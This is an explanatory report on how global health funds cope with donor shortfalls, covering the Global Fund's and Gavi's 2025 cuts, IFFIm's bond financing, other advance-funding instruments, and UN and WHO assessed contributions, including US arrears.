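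It did identify one serious gap, which was that staff lacked full information about other donors' cuts and so could not account for them consistently. A country might therefore lose American money after the Fund had set its new budget, and that budget would then need a second revision.

The Inspector General suggested that in any future cut the Fund might take more than it needs at first and then return the surplus to the countries hit hardest. This would help when news about other donors arrives late, but programmes would have to make deeper cuts immediately and then rebuild some of what they had closed.

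Civil society groups complained mostly about speed and information. Fionnuala Murphy of the charity Frontline AIDS called the cuts "the largest and fastest reprogramming the Global Fund has ever had to do" (Green, 2025, *Global Fund plans to cut $1.4 billion from grants*). She praised the Fund for stressing community involvement, but warned that community-led organisations would worry wherever information did not reach them. Some feared a repeat of the disruption caused by the US aid freeze earlier in the year. The Inspector General's favourable rating does not resolve these complaints, because the review did not cover communication with countries.

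In July 2026, the delegation that represents charities from developing countries on the Fund's board reported that some countries had prepared applications for the next cycle, Grant Cycle 8, within an "ambitious three-month timeframe" while still completing their reduced grants (DCNGO, 2026).

The size of the cut looks reasonable in hindsight. In March 2026 about US$1.9 billion of the adjusted pledges was still unpaid, which is more than the Fund had removed from grants. If the Fund had waited for donors to pay, countries would have planned to spend money that did not arrive.

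### Gavi's smaller plan

Gavi had the advantage of knowing about its shortfall before the new period began. In June 2024 its board had approved a plan costing US$11.9 billion, but by July 2025 the estimated cost had risen to US$13.0 billion, according to Gavi's *AFC Committee Chair Report* (2025). The estimate rose because of outside pressures and because of additions that the board's programme committee had recommended. The board then settled on US$10 billion, 16% less than the original plan and 23% less than the updated one. The "US$3 billion gap" in many news reports is the difference between the updated plan and the US$10 billion.

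Board members agreed on the main reductions at a retreat in July 2025 and settled most of the details in December. The next table lists the largest changes and some smaller ones that affected particular countries.

| Area | Change |
|---|---|
| Cash grants to countries for health systems, vaccine campaigns and technical help | Down 22% |
| Global and regional work by WHO, UNICEF and other core partners | Down about 45% from 2021–2025, or 56% after inflation |
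| Vaccine stockpiles for outbreaks | Forecast lowered by about US$200 million |
| Contingency money for buying vaccines | Halved from US$200 million |
| Malaria vaccine | Support limited to 70% of areas with moderate or high transmission |
| Polio vaccine for middle-income countries that no longer qualify for general support | Ends in 2026 for four countries and by 2028 for nine others |
| Gavi's own operating costs | Down from US$205 million in 2025 to a planned US$138 million in 2027 |
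| Fragile and humanitarian settings | Up 15% |

Gavi could not have closed the gap by shrinking its headquarters. *CEO's Report* (Nishtar, 2026) puts the reduction in Gavi's workforce at 33%. If operating costs stay at the 2027 level until 2030, Gavi will save about US$0.3 billion over five years compared with the 2025 level, or a tenth of the gap.

**Vaccine budgets.** Gavi used to approve almost any vaccine that an eligible country was ready to introduce. It now gives each country a budget. Health Policy Watch's *Gavi Cuts Staff and Support to WHO and UNICEF* reports that these budgets account for nearly 90% of Gavi's money for buying vaccines. Some vaccines are guaranteed, including those against measles, pneumococcal disease, rotavirus and human papillomavirus (HPV). For the rest, countries receive a discretionary sum that is larger where more young children die and national income is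 lower.

The poorest countries will get at least enough discretionary money to continue their existing programmes, but countries moving towards paying for their own vaccines have no such guarantee. Minutes of the December meeting (Gavi, 2025) record board members' concern that some of these countries might have to shrink or end programmes. The new system gives health ministries more freedom, but also makes them responsible for choosing which vaccine to give up.

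Countries already using the malaria vaccine in more than 70% of eligible areas will see no change until the end of 2026. Gavi's *Review of Decisions* (2025) then lowers the limit on the share of eligible areas Gavi funds from 85% to 70% over 2027 and 2028. A country at 85% will have to find other funding for more than a sixth of its programme or stop vaccinating in the areas Gavi no longer funds. Twenty-five countries had introduced the vaccine by early 2026, and Gavi expects only three to five more to do so by 2030.

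In May 2025 Gavi stopped approving new vaccine support while it worked out what it could afford. It did not settle the design of country budgets until December, so countries waited about seven months to learn what they could plan for.

**Outbreaks.** The lower stockpile forecast followed the worst year for outbreaks since at least 2021. Gavi supported vaccination against 66 outbreaks in 2025, compared with an average of 28 a year in 2016–2020, and most of the increase came from cholera. Nishtar reported in July 2026 that Gavi had replenished all its stockpiles for the year and that supplies of cholera vaccine were meeting demand. Gavi also approved up to US$50 million from a separate emergency fund in May 2026 to respond to an Ebola outbreak. If outbreaks continue at this rate, Gavi will have less contingency money in the later years of the period.

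Gavi (2025) presented the 15% increase for fragile settings as evidence that it was protecting the most vulnerable, but some board members were worried about reductions in the same programme. Spending is rising compared with the previous period but will be lower than Gavi had planned before the shortfall, so both descriptions can be correct. The programme must also now pay about US$100 million for waivers that excuse countries in crisis from helping to pay for their vaccines. About half of the children who have never received a routine vaccine live in fragile settings.

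### What the American money changed

In July 2026 the United States agreed to release US$600 million, a fifth of the US$3 billion gap, but this has not yet reversed any of the main cuts. In December 2025 Gavi planned to spend US$1.5 billion more than its qualifying resources. By the July 2026 board meeting, a few weeks before the American announcement, the difference had narrowed to about US$0.9 billion. The US$600 million would cover two thirds of that. If Gavi had already counted the American money in its unconfirmed income, the release would mostly make the US$10 billion plan more certain and do little to expand it.

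The money could more directly affect one cut, Gavi's limit on how many countries could switch to the six-in-one childhood vaccine. Gavi set the limit to stay within budget, but the United States now wants it to replace the five-in-one vaccine with the six-in-one. Nishtar told the board that a larger order might lower the six-in-one's price to that of the two vaccines it replaces, which could make the limit unnecessary. Nearly all the countries Gavi supports were interested in switching. These factors all favour lifting the limit, but nothing comparable favours restoring the malaria or polio support.

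The United States used to provide about 13% of Gavi's funding, according to KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*, but further payments are uncertain. Gavi would take a risk by using a one-off release of funds to restart programmes that need money every year.

### Measured effects and modelled deaths

Gavi told its board in December 2025 that its smaller plan could prevent almost one million fewer future deaths than the original. This is the best-known estimate of harm from Gavi's cuts, and it comes from a model. Such models multiply the expected fall in the number of people vaccinated by the deaths that each vaccine prevents, including deaths many years later. The result depends on which vaccines countries drop, and they had not yet decided when Gavi made the estimate. The estimate also compares the new plan with a larger one that donors never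 funded, so it does not mean that a million more people will die than in the previous five years.

Despite this estimate, in July 2026 the board kept Gavi's public targets of reaching 500 million children and preventing 8 to 9 million deaths by 2030 (Gavi, 2026). Because the target range spans one million deaths, Gavi could still meet it even if the model is correct that one million fewer deaths will be prevented.

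Nobody has yet measured the effect on vaccination. The new period began in January 2026. WHO and UNICEF publish each year's vaccination figures the following July, so the first figures for 2026 should appear in mid-2027.

More is known about the Global Fund's cut, and the number of people treated does not seem to have fallen. Programmes in the countries where the Fund invests had 25.6 million people on antiretroviral therapy in 2024 and 26.9 million in 2025. They treated 7.4 million people for tuberculosis in each year. The Global Fund (2026) credits countries and communities with protecting essential services in a difficult year.

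But these totals would miss much of the harm. They include programmes that the Fund did not pay for, and they count the services that it told countries to protect first. Prevention fared worse. UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS agency, reported in late 2025 that the number of people receiving HIV prevention drugs had fallen by 64% in Burundi, 38% in Uganda and 21% in Viet Nam. The United States had paid for much of this work directly, and it cut its own programmes months before the Fund cut its grants, so we can't tell from the national figures how much of the fall each cut caused.

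In 2012, Justin Cohen and colleagues reviewed 75 occasions since the 1930s when malaria had returned after a period of control. Researchers had blamed 68 of them at least partly on weaker control programmes, which were most often weakened by a lack of money. The review shows that the harm from a budget cut can appear some time later, when a fund's annual results may already have made the cut look harmless. It covers only places where malaria came back, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a cut leads to a resurgence.

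### Why the funds could cut, and who bore it

Much of what the two funds buy is still useful in smaller quantities. A country that can afford 10% fewer vaccine doses or mosquito nets can still protect roughly 90% as many people, and more if it drops the least useful deliveries first. Gavi could reduce malaria support from 85% to 70% of eligible areas without making the vaccine less effective for the children who still receive it. Laboratories, disease surveillance and expert staff are harder to scale down. A team that loses 45% of its budget may lose the only person who knows how to do a particular job, and the cuts to WHO, UNICEF and Gavi's own staff carry this risk.

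Cutting early also helped. The Global Fund acted while about three quarters of its grant money was still unspent. If it had waited until only a quarter was left, it would have had to cut 43% of that money to save the same US$1.43 billion. Gavi made its cuts before 2026, so it had to break fewer promises.

Some countries could also pay more themselves, but their ability to pay varies. All the countries that owed Gavi a share of their vaccine costs for 2025 paid in full, a record total of US$302 million, and Gavi expects such payments to double between the last five-year period and this one. But Ukraine, Cuba, Viet Nam and Bhutan have asked Gavi to extend its polio vaccine support, and Gavi considers the programmes in Bolivia and Indonesia, which has had recent polio outbreaks, to be at risk as well. Ending the support for the nine lower-middle-income countries shifts only about US$29 million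 to their governments, but a polio outbreak in one country could spread to others.

In all three shortfalls, the funds tried to protect people who were already receiving treatment, and the losses fell more heavily on people who had not yet started. The Transitional Funding Mechanism excluded expansion, the 2025 priorities restricted new users of HIV prevention drugs, and Gavi expects countries to introduce fewer new vaccines. This approach has a good medical reason, since stopping HIV treatment can kill a patient and encourage drug resistance. It also makes the harm less visible, because nobody keeps a list of the people who would have been vaccinated or protected from infection.

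The 2025 cut had little effect on the donors whose missing payments caused it. The Global Fund's formula took money from countries according to how much they had left to spend, regardless of which donors had failed to pay. Gavi had one penalty, the loss of a board seat, but the United States now expects to get its seat back.

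## Can pledges be made binding, or spent before they are paid?

Eleven governments have made pledges to Gavi that they cannot legally revoke, some with payment schedules 20 years long. The payments go to the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which borrows against them so that Gavi can buy vaccines years before the donors pay. According to Gavi's *IFFIm Board Chair Report* (2026), IFFIm has delivered US$6.6 billion since 2006, about 17% of Gavi's funding.

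### How IFFIm turns promises into cash

IFFIm is a British charity with unpaid trustees and no employees. Gavi does its administration and the World Bank manages its money. The process has four steps:

1. A donor signs an agreement with Gavi that fixes the amount and date of every payment, and Gavi transfers the right to those payments to IFFIm.
2. Each year Gavi tells IFFIm and the World Bank how much it hopes to receive, and they agree on a sum, as GlobalCapital's *IFFIm begins review of its future as Lay hands reins to Baker* describes.
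3. The World Bank sells bonds to investors on IFFIm's behalf, and IFFIm passes money to Gavi.
4. The donors pay IFFIm on the agreed dates, and IFFIm uses their money to pay interest and redeem the bonds.

Suppose a donor signs for ten yearly payments of US$10 million, the first due in a year. IFFIm paid 4% interest on its latest large bond, in April 2026. At that rate the first payment is worth 10 ÷ 1.04, or US$9.6 million, today, and the tenth is worth 10 ÷ 1.04¹⁰, or US$6.8 million. All ten together are worth

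10 × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.04 = US$81.1 million

If IFFIm borrowed US$81.1 million at 4%, the ten payments would exactly cover the loan and US$18.9 million in interest. But IFFIm's rules set a lower limit, which at the end of 2025 was 76.2% of the present value of its donors' pledges. The rest protected bondholders against losses. The next table applies that limit to the example at three interest rates.

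| Interest rate | Value today (US$ million) | Most IFFIm could borrow at once (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.7 | 72.2 |
| 4% | 81.1 | 61.8 |
| 6% | 73.6 | 56.1 |

Gavi does not lose the money that IFFIm cannot borrow. It receives that part later, as the donors pay and the debt shrinks.

IFFIm's bonds usually fall due after three to five years, well before the donors finish paying, so it often sells new bonds to repay old ones. It also keeps at least a year's worth of debt payments in reserve. For both reasons, IFFIm (2026) had raised US$11.3 billion from investors by April 2026, much more than the US$6.6 billion that Gavi received. That month, US$1 billion of bonds from 2021 paying 1% interest fell due, and IFFIm sold another US$1 billion paying 4%.

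### Donors, totals and payment record

IFFIm's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* lists every grant that donors had signed by the end of 2025. The ratings in the table are from Standard & Poor's (S&P), which grades how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA the highest grade.

| Donor | First grant signed | Total signed (US$ million) | S&P rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2006 | 3,486 | AA |
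| France | 2006 | 1,633 | A+ |
| Norway | 2006 | 932 | AAA |
| Italy | 2006 | 768 | BBB+ |
| Netherlands | 2009 | 454 | AAA |
| Spain | 2006 | 428 | A+ |
| Sweden | 2006 | 302 | AAA |
| Australia | 2011 | 250 | AAA |
| Canada | 2023 | 91 | AAA |
| Brazil | 2018 | 20 | BB |
| South Africa | 2007 | 20 | BB |
| **Total** | | **8,385** | |

By April 2026 IFFIm put the total at US$9.7 billion, payable through 2037. This probably includes the roughly US$800 million that six donors pledged around Gavi's 2025 summit, and different exchange rates may explain the rest of the change in the total. Gavi counts only US$566 million from these new pledges for 2026–2030, so the spendable sum can be much smaller than the amount pledged.

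Donors had paid US$6 billion by the end of 2025. IFFIm reports that some have occasionally paid late, but describes the delays as administrative and too small to affect its finances. This record is far better than that of the Global Fund's Seventh Replenishment, partly because a government that doubts it can pay for 20 years is unlikely to sign.

The schedules have nevertheless outlasted the governments that signed them. In June 2022 Britain's Conservative government signed a schedule of payments totalling £461 million, due from October 2026 to October 2029. Before the first payment fell due, voters replaced that government and its successor cut the aid budget. An ordinary pledge would have been easy to reduce at that point.

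### The one condition on payment

Donors may pay IFFIm less if poor countries fall far behind on their debts to the International Monetary Fund. IFFIm assigned fixed weights to 71 countries, from 0.5% for South Sudan to 5% for large countries such as Nigeria. A donor can reduce each payment by the combined weight of the countries in prolonged arrears. If Nigeria (5%) and Zambia (1%) were both in prolonged arrears, a payment of US$10 million would shrink to US$9.4 million. Later payments go back up when a country clears its arrears.

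This mainly helped European governments with their accounts. Because an outside event could reduce the payments, they could record each payment as spending in the year they made it, instead of adding the whole promise to their national debt at the start. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, accepted this treatment in 2005.

The condition costs little at present. No country on the list was in prolonged arrears in March 2026. At the end of 2025, the World Bank's model reduced the expected value of future payments by 4.6% to account for the condition, compared with 17.6% when IFFIm began. The model assumes that countries will behave roughly as they have since 1981, so a debt crisis affecting many of them at once would reduce payments by more than the model predicts.

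### What borrowing costs

IFFIm borrows almost as cheaply as its donors. Over its lifetime it has paid an average of 0.36 percentage points above SOFR, a standard US overnight interest rate, while its donors would have paid 0.26. The difference comes to US$1 million a year on each US$1 billion of debt. Investors offered to buy US$3.8 billion of the April 2026 bond, almost four times the amount for sale.

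The interest itself costs much more than that difference. In 2025 IFFIm's interest expense was US$145 million, partly offset by the US$84 million it earned on its investments. The US$145 million includes the contracts that convert its fixed-rate bonds to floating dollar rates, which make IFFIm's costs rise and fall with short-term interest rates. IFFIm uses similar contracts to convert foreign-currency pledges into dollars. Gavi told its board in July that it protects only about 55% of its direct pledges against exchange-rate changes.

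IFFIm's credit rating depends on its donors' creditworthiness. It began with an AAA rating and lost it after the agencies downgraded France and the United Kingdom. In 2025 S&P rated it AA, Moody's Aa1 and Fitch AA−, all high grades. Moody's noted that the United Kingdom owed about 42% of the remaining pledges. Fitch changed its outlook for IFFIm to negative after doing the same for France.

A lower rating can also reduce how much IFFIm may borrow. Until 2020, the World Bank required IFFIm to leave an extra 12% of its pledges' value unused, to protect the Bank on its currency and interest-rate contracts with IFFIm. The Bank dropped the requirement after IFFIm paid it US$200 million in advance, which the Bank repaid with interest by 2025.

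### Was it worth paying to spend earlier?

At 4% interest, Gavi gives up almost a third of a payment due in ten years to have the money now. For vaccines this can be worthwhile, because money that arrives in ten years cannot save a child who dies of measles this year. Vaccinating many children at once also slows the spread of disease to others, and large early orders may persuade manufacturers to expand production and lower prices. But if a vaccine will soon be much cheaper, or a country's clinics cannot yet deliver more doses, waiting may protect more children.

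Owen Barder and Ethan Yeh of the Center for Global Development modelled this choice in 2006, before the first bond, and found that the health gains from earlier and more predictable spending outweighed the cost of borrowing. A 2011 evaluation for Gavi by the consultancy HLSP was broadly favourable. Both studies predate the recent rise in interest rates, so they leave open whether borrowing at 4% is worthwhile.

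IFFIm's estimates of its own impact are hard to check because they depend on a guess about what donors would have given, and when, if IFFIm had not existed. In April 2026 it estimated that its money had let Gavi immunise 233 million additional children, 142 million of them much earlier than would otherwise have been possible. Three months later its chair put the number of additional children at more than 265 million.

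Borrowing early has probably become less valuable since 2006. According to an IFFIm (2026) newsletter, Gavi had no formal replenishment cycle in IFFIm's early years, so bonds gave it large sums that it could not easily have raised otherwise. Now that Gavi holds regular rounds, being able to choose when to draw the money may matter more. It can take a large sum in a year of heavy demand and less the next year, while donors' payments stay the same.

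In 2025, IFFIm commissioned a review of its future. IFFIm's chair told Gavi's board the review had confirmed that the model was robust and had strong development impact. The reviewers consulted donors, the World Bank, Gavi, the banks that sell the bonds and rating agencies, many of which have a stake in IFFIm's survival. IFFIm expects to decide on reforms in December 2026.

### The objections

A government that wants to pay for vaccines now could borrow the money itself and give it to Gavi. It could usually borrow slightly more cheaply than IFFIm, and it would not need a separate charity, a reserve or a borrowing limit. For such a government, IFFIm's main advantage is that it spreads the cost over many annual budgets. Critics can reasonably call this a way of borrowing without showing the debt. Defenders can reply that the vaccines would otherwise have waited, because finance ministries were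 not going to provide billions of dollars at once.

If payments are binding, other programmes must also absorb the whole of any cut to the aid budget. If a government owes IFFIm a tenth of its aid budget and then halves the budget, the IFFIm payments take up a fifth of what remains. A later government may also count the old debt as part of a new pledge, as Norway did in 2025.

Spending pledges early also shrinks Gavi's own future income unless donors make large new pledges. In 2025 donors paid IFFIm US$516 million, but Gavi received US$440 million, and IFFIm reduced its debt by a net US$214 million. IFFIm gave Gavi's core programmes US$2.3 billion in 2021–2025 and expects to provide US$1.34 billion in 2026–2030, a fall of 42%.

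### Why the United States has stayed out

The United States has never been an IFFIm donor. KFF's *The U.S. Government and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (2026) reports that the country does not support the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccine either, and refers to restrictions on American participation in both schemes.

The basic obstacle is the Antideficiency Act, which generally forbids US federal agencies to commit money before Congress has appropriated it. A US official therefore cannot sign a 20-year payment schedule that depends on future Congresses to fund each instalment. Congress could appropriate the full amount at the start, but the government would then have no need to spread the cost over 20 budgets.

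American law allows long commitments when the money is already available. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, signs agreements with poor countries that typically last five years, and it sets aside the full cost before work begins. This protects a programme from later votes on new money, although the agency still controls the payments and Congress can take back unspent money.

Budget law does not explain every absence. Germany and Japan, both large donors to the Global Fund, do not appear among IFFIm's donors either.

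### Paying companies for vaccines in advance

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product, or to subsidise its price, if companies supply it. Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation promised US$1.5 billion in this way to encourage manufacturers to produce enough pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries. Gavi and the recipient countries paid at most US$3.50 a dose, and the donors' money raised the price to about US$7 for roughly the first fifth of the doses. In return, companies agreed to keep supplying the vaccine at the lower price for ten years.

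The World Bank agreed to pass the money to Gavi on schedule even if a donor paid late or not at all, so the Bank, not Gavi or the manufacturers, carried the risk that a donor would fail to pay. The commitment began in 2010 and ended in 2020, but some supply contracts run until 2029.

In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such subsidy. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average about five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine, though the economists could not rule out other reasons for the difference. The charity MSF objected that much of the subsidy went to two large companies, Pfizer and GSK, which had already developed their vaccines for rich countries.

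### Loans against signed agreements

Gavi can also borrow directly. The European Investment Bank (EIB), the European Union's public lender, lent it €600 million in 2022 ahead of donors' payments, and Gavi repaid the money. The current facility is worth €1 billion. Gavi's *Amendment and utilisation of the European Investment Bank (EIB) Frontloading Facility* (2026) asked the board in July for permission to borrow up to €500 million from it. allAfrica's *Gavi Doubles Down On Global Immunization Drive, Targets 500 Million More Children* reported that the board approved an extension through the end of 2026.

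Gavi's *Summary of key terms* (2026) allows loans of 18 months to six years. In April 2026 a three-year loan would have cost about 2.5% a year in interest, or about €12.6 million a year on €500 million, though the rate can change during the loan.

Gavi must use signed donor agreements as security when it borrows, but its greater worry is donors that have not signed. It can use the loan to cover a delay in their payments. If they never pay, however, Gavi will have spent another donor's future payment early, and it will run short when the loan falls due.

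The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a government agency that lends and invests abroad, once offered a similar service. Gavi (2022) announced a credit line of up to US$1 billion so that it could spend pledges for COVID-19 vaccines before donors paid them. Under the terms in Gavi (2023), Gavi would pay interest of 0.25 percentage points above the six-month US Treasury rate on what it borrowed, with no fee for leaving the line unused. The DFC had only a limited right to recover the loan from Gavi, so it shared the risk that donors would not pay. By 2024 the DFC expected the line to help pay for up to 1.08 billion doses of routine and COVID-19 vaccines.

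The credit line no longer seems to be available. In August 2026 KFF described it in the past tense, and Gavi's *Implications and anticipated impacts* (2026) calls the EIB facility the only one "currently available" for direct grants. Neither source explains what happened. A credit line from a donor government is a weak safeguard if that government might stop its grants and lending together.

### IDA's promissory notes

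The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, the International Development Association (IDA), sets a timetable for donors' payments during each replenishment. A donor signs a formal commitment and usually pays it in three yearly instalments, either in cash or in promissory notes. IDA cashes the notes over about nine years because the projects it finances spend slowly. A parliament can therefore approve a large contribution now while the treasury pays for it over most of a decade.

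The notes do not protect IDA from a legislature that refuses to approve the money. Donors may make their commitments conditional on later votes. In the mid-1990s the United States fell more than US$900 million behind on its contributions after Congress approved less than the administration had promised. Other donors created a temporary fund in 1996 to keep IDA lending, and excluded American companies from contracts the fund financed. This put pressure on the United States, but IDA still had to wait for the overdue money.

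### Which risks remain

Each instrument protects against some of the three main risks in a replenishment: donors may pay late, fail to pay within the cycle, or pledge less next time.

| Instrument | Late payment | Non-payment within a cycle | Smaller pledge next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFFIm | Covered by its reserve and by borrowing | Greatly reduced by binding agreements | Reduced only for payments already signed for later cycles |
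| Advance market commitment | Covered by the World Bank | Covered by the World Bank | Not covered after the promised money runs out |
| EIB loans | Covered for signed agreements | Not covered, because Gavi must repay | Not covered |
| DFC credit line, when available | Covered up to the credit limit | Partly shared with the lender | Not covered |
| IDA promissory notes | Reduced by a fixed timetable | Reduced once the donor has issued the notes | Not covered |

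Even IFFIm leaves Gavi with some of the second risk. If a donor defaulted, IFFIm would pay its bondholders first, and it can postpone grants to Gavi to do so.

Only a long schedule substantially reduces the third risk. A 20-year agreement spans four of Gavi's five-year periods, and a donor cannot reduce the payments when the next round begins. The donor can still refuse to sign another agreement, or deduct what it already owes from its next direct pledge. To keep its income steady, a fund would need donors to sign new schedules well before the old ones end, but IFFIm recorded no new pledges in its accounts for 2024 or 2025.

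## Are assessed contributions more dependable?

Governments have not paid assessed contributions more reliably than their pledges to the Global Fund, even though assessed contributions are legally binding. From 2023 to 2025 the United Nations collected about 87% of what it billed for its regular budget, which covers its headquarters, political missions and human rights work. The United States owed most of the rest. Assessed contributions still have two advantages over pledges. The amount members owe seldom changes much from one budget to the next, and an unpaid bill remains a debt that a government may later have to settle.

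### How the UN works out each bill

A state that joins the UN accepts a duty to pay, because the UN Charter makes members responsible for the organisation's expenses. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, decides how to divide those expenses. It votes on a budget every year and resets each member's share every three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

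The scale starts with each country's share of world income, averaged over several years. Countries with large foreign debts get a deduction, and so do countries where income per head is below the world average. The second deduction is 80% of the percentage gap between the country's income per head and the world average, so a country at half the average has 40% of its income excluded. Richer members make up the difference. The Assembly then applies a minimum share of 0.001% and a maximum of 22%.

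On the 2026 budget of US$3.45 billion, the minimum contribution is US$34,500 and the maximum is about US$759 million. Only the United States pays the maximum. China pays just over 20%, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026), up from about 1% in 2000. The formula raised China's share as its economy grew, so China did not have to announce the increase at a pledging conference.

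The UN then invoices its members, who have 30 days to pay. Agencies such as WHO are legally separate, with their own treaties and budgets, but many use the UN's scale or something close to it.

### Two years of arrears

Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. Suppose a member starts with no debt, owes the same sum every year and always pays the same share, p, of it. It reaches the limit after

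n = 2 ÷ (1 − p) years

| Share of dues paid each year | Years until the vote is at risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 17% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 75% | 8 |
| 90% | 20 |

The second row matches an estimate in CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?* that an 83% cut in American funding would put the country's vote at risk after three years. A member that reaches the limit can get its vote back by paying just enough to fall below it, so it can owe almost two years' dues indefinitely. The penalty also doesn't affect votes in the Security Council.

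Most of the members that lose their votes are small, poor or under sanctions. Iran and Venezuela lost theirs in January 2022. Iran blamed American sanctions for blocking its bank transfers. It recovered its vote within weeks, after South Korea paid the debt out of frozen Iranian money. The Assembly may let a member keep voting if it cannot pay for reasons beyond its control.

The Assembly has never enforced the rule against a great power. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping operations they opposed, even after the International Court of Justice advised that the costs were expenses of the organisation. By 1964 the Soviet Union was far enough behind on its payments to lose its vote. The Assembly avoided a confrontation by holding almost no votes for a whole session, and in 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the penalty.

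In 2026 the United States came close to the limit. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, said in August the country would probably lose its vote in January unless it paid more, according to KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*. In September it paid US$725 million to the regular budget and US$102 million for peacekeeping. A UN spokesman then said the country was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027, the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported.

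At the end of that month the United States still owed US$1.31 billion to the regular budget and US$2.95 billion for peacekeeping, a total of US$4.26 billion. Two years of American dues come to roughly US$4.3 billion at recent budget levels, so the payment seems to have left the debt just below the limit. The administration gave no reason for paying, and the president was due to address the Assembly shortly afterwards, which could also explain the timing. Even if Article 19 did prompt the payment, the payment covered less than a fifth of the debt.

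### The case for dues

Member states owe assessed contributions even if they take no new decision, whereas a replenishment depends on governments choosing to pledge. The organisation therefore does not need to produce an investment case or send officials to dozens of capitals every few years. It can also estimate next year's assessments from this year's.

Assessed contributions also spread the cost more widely. The UN's regular budget is as concentrated as if about ten members paid equal shares, compared with about six equal donors for the Global Fund's latest round. The ceiling on each member's share exists partly to limit dependence on a single member, but two countries still owe 42% of the total.

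Some political scientists care more about who decides how an organisation spends its money. Devi Sridhar and Ngaire Woods argued in 2013 that voluntary funding, of the kind that supports Gavi and the Global Fund, lets donors steer international health bodies towards their own priorities, which they called "Trojan multilateralism". Erin Graham has traced the same change across the UN, where earmarked gifts now pay for work that members did not choose collectively. With assessed contributions, the governing body sets the programme first and all members help pay for the whole of it.

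In practice, a large member can refuse to pay for the parts of the budget it dislikes. The United States has held back about US$153 million in what it calls "policy-based withholdings", including US$10.6 million meant for the UN Human Rights Council.

### WHO let its dues shrink

WHO was at first funded mainly by dues. According to the historians Theodore Brown, Marcos Cueto and Elizabeth Fee, dues had fallen to about 55% of its funding by 1986–1987, and voluntary contributions exceeded them in the early 1990s. By 2020–2021, dues covered only about 16% of the budget. The rest was voluntary, and donors had earmarked most of it for particular diseases or projects.

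WHO's members caused this by freezing their own dues. They stopped real growth in the regular budget in the early 1980s and later stopped nominal growth. For about a decade, until 2017, dues stayed at roughly US$929 million for each two-year budget, while inflation reduced their value. Governments that wanted WHO to do more gave extra money for the work they preferred.

In May 2022, after the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed the problem, members decided to raise dues to half of WHO's 2022–2023 base budget, then about US$4.36 billion, by 2030–2031 at the latest. The base budget covers core programmes but excludes emergency appeals and most polio work.

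| Two-year budget | Dues (US$ million) | Increase | Share of the 2022–2023 base budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 957 | – | 22% |
| 2024–2025 | 1,148 | 20% | 26% |
| 2026–2027 | 1,378 | 20% | 32% |
| Target for 2030–2031 | 2,182 | 58% | 50% |

WHO members agreed to the second increase in dues in May 2025, when many were cutting their aid budgets and the organization's largest contributor had said it would leave. This is good evidence that governments can raise dues when they want to. But reaching the target on time would take two more increases of about 26% each, and the World Health Assembly, where all members vote, must approve each one separately.

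WHO also adopted the replenishment model. It needed an estimated US$7.1 billion in voluntary contributions for 2025–2028, and in May 2024 it launched its first "investment round", which ended at the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro that November. By then it had about US$1.7 billion in pledges. Other funding expected from partnerships and existing agreements brought the total to about US$3.8 billion, 53% of the target. Although its members had just voted to raise their assessed contributions, WHO still relied on voluntary contributions for most of its income.

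### The American exit from WHO

President Trump ordered the withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the United States declared it complete on 22 January 2026. The country had paid no dues for 2024 or 2025. Health Policy Watch's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* gives the debt as US$130.3 million for each year, about US$260 million in all. Just Security, an online law journal, puts the total at US$133 million or more, counting about US$65 million for each year. WHO bills its larger contributors half in dollars and half in Swiss francs, which may explain why one annual figure is half the other.

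WHO's constitution has no clause that lets a member leave. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave, but Congress required it to give one year's notice and pay what it owed for the current fiscal year. It gave notice but had not paid when the notice period ended (Jerving, 2026, *Can the US formally withdraw from WHO without paying its debts?*). A State Department official denied that the law makes payment a condition of leaving, and a spokesperson told reporters that Americans had "paid more than enough" (RNZ, 2026).

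WHO has also said it is unclear whether the "current fiscal year" means 2025 or includes part or all of 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M*. The answer would change how much the US owes but probably not whether it pays, since WHO has no practical way to make a former member do so.

The US exit cost WHO more in voluntary income than in dues. Health Policy Watch's *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* reports that WHO expected US$750.9 million from the United States for 2024–2025, of which US$490.3 million was voluntary. Total American contributions in 2022–2023 were US$1.284 billion. A government that falls out with an organisation can stop paying both its dues and its voluntary contributions at the same time.

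The higher dues do not fill the gap either. The United States owed 22% of WHO's dues. If the other members pay their 20% increase in full and nobody takes over the American share, WHO will collect 1.2 × 0.78, or about 94% of what it would have collected before the increase with the United States paying.

In May 2025 WHO's members approved a base budget of US$4.2 billion for 2026–2027, about a fifth less than WHO had first proposed. WHO planned to cut its workforce by a quarter, according to domain-b's *US Formally Exits World Health Organization*. By February 2026 it had laid off 1,241 people and another 1,162 had left, according to Particle.news' *WHO Board Weighs U.S. Withdrawal as Agency Seeks $1 Billion*. By then Argentina had also given notice of withdrawal.

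### What the UN collects

The UN's regular budget is a better test because dues pay for almost all of it. The last column below shows all the cash received in a year, including payments of old debts, as a percentage of the dues billed that year, so it can exceed 100%. The percentages are approximate.

| Year | Unpaid at the end of the year (US$ million) | Cash received as a share of the year's bills |
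|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 711 | 94% |
| 2020 | 808 | 97% |
| 2021 | 434 | 113% |
| 2022 | 330 | 104% |
| 2023 | 859 | 82% |
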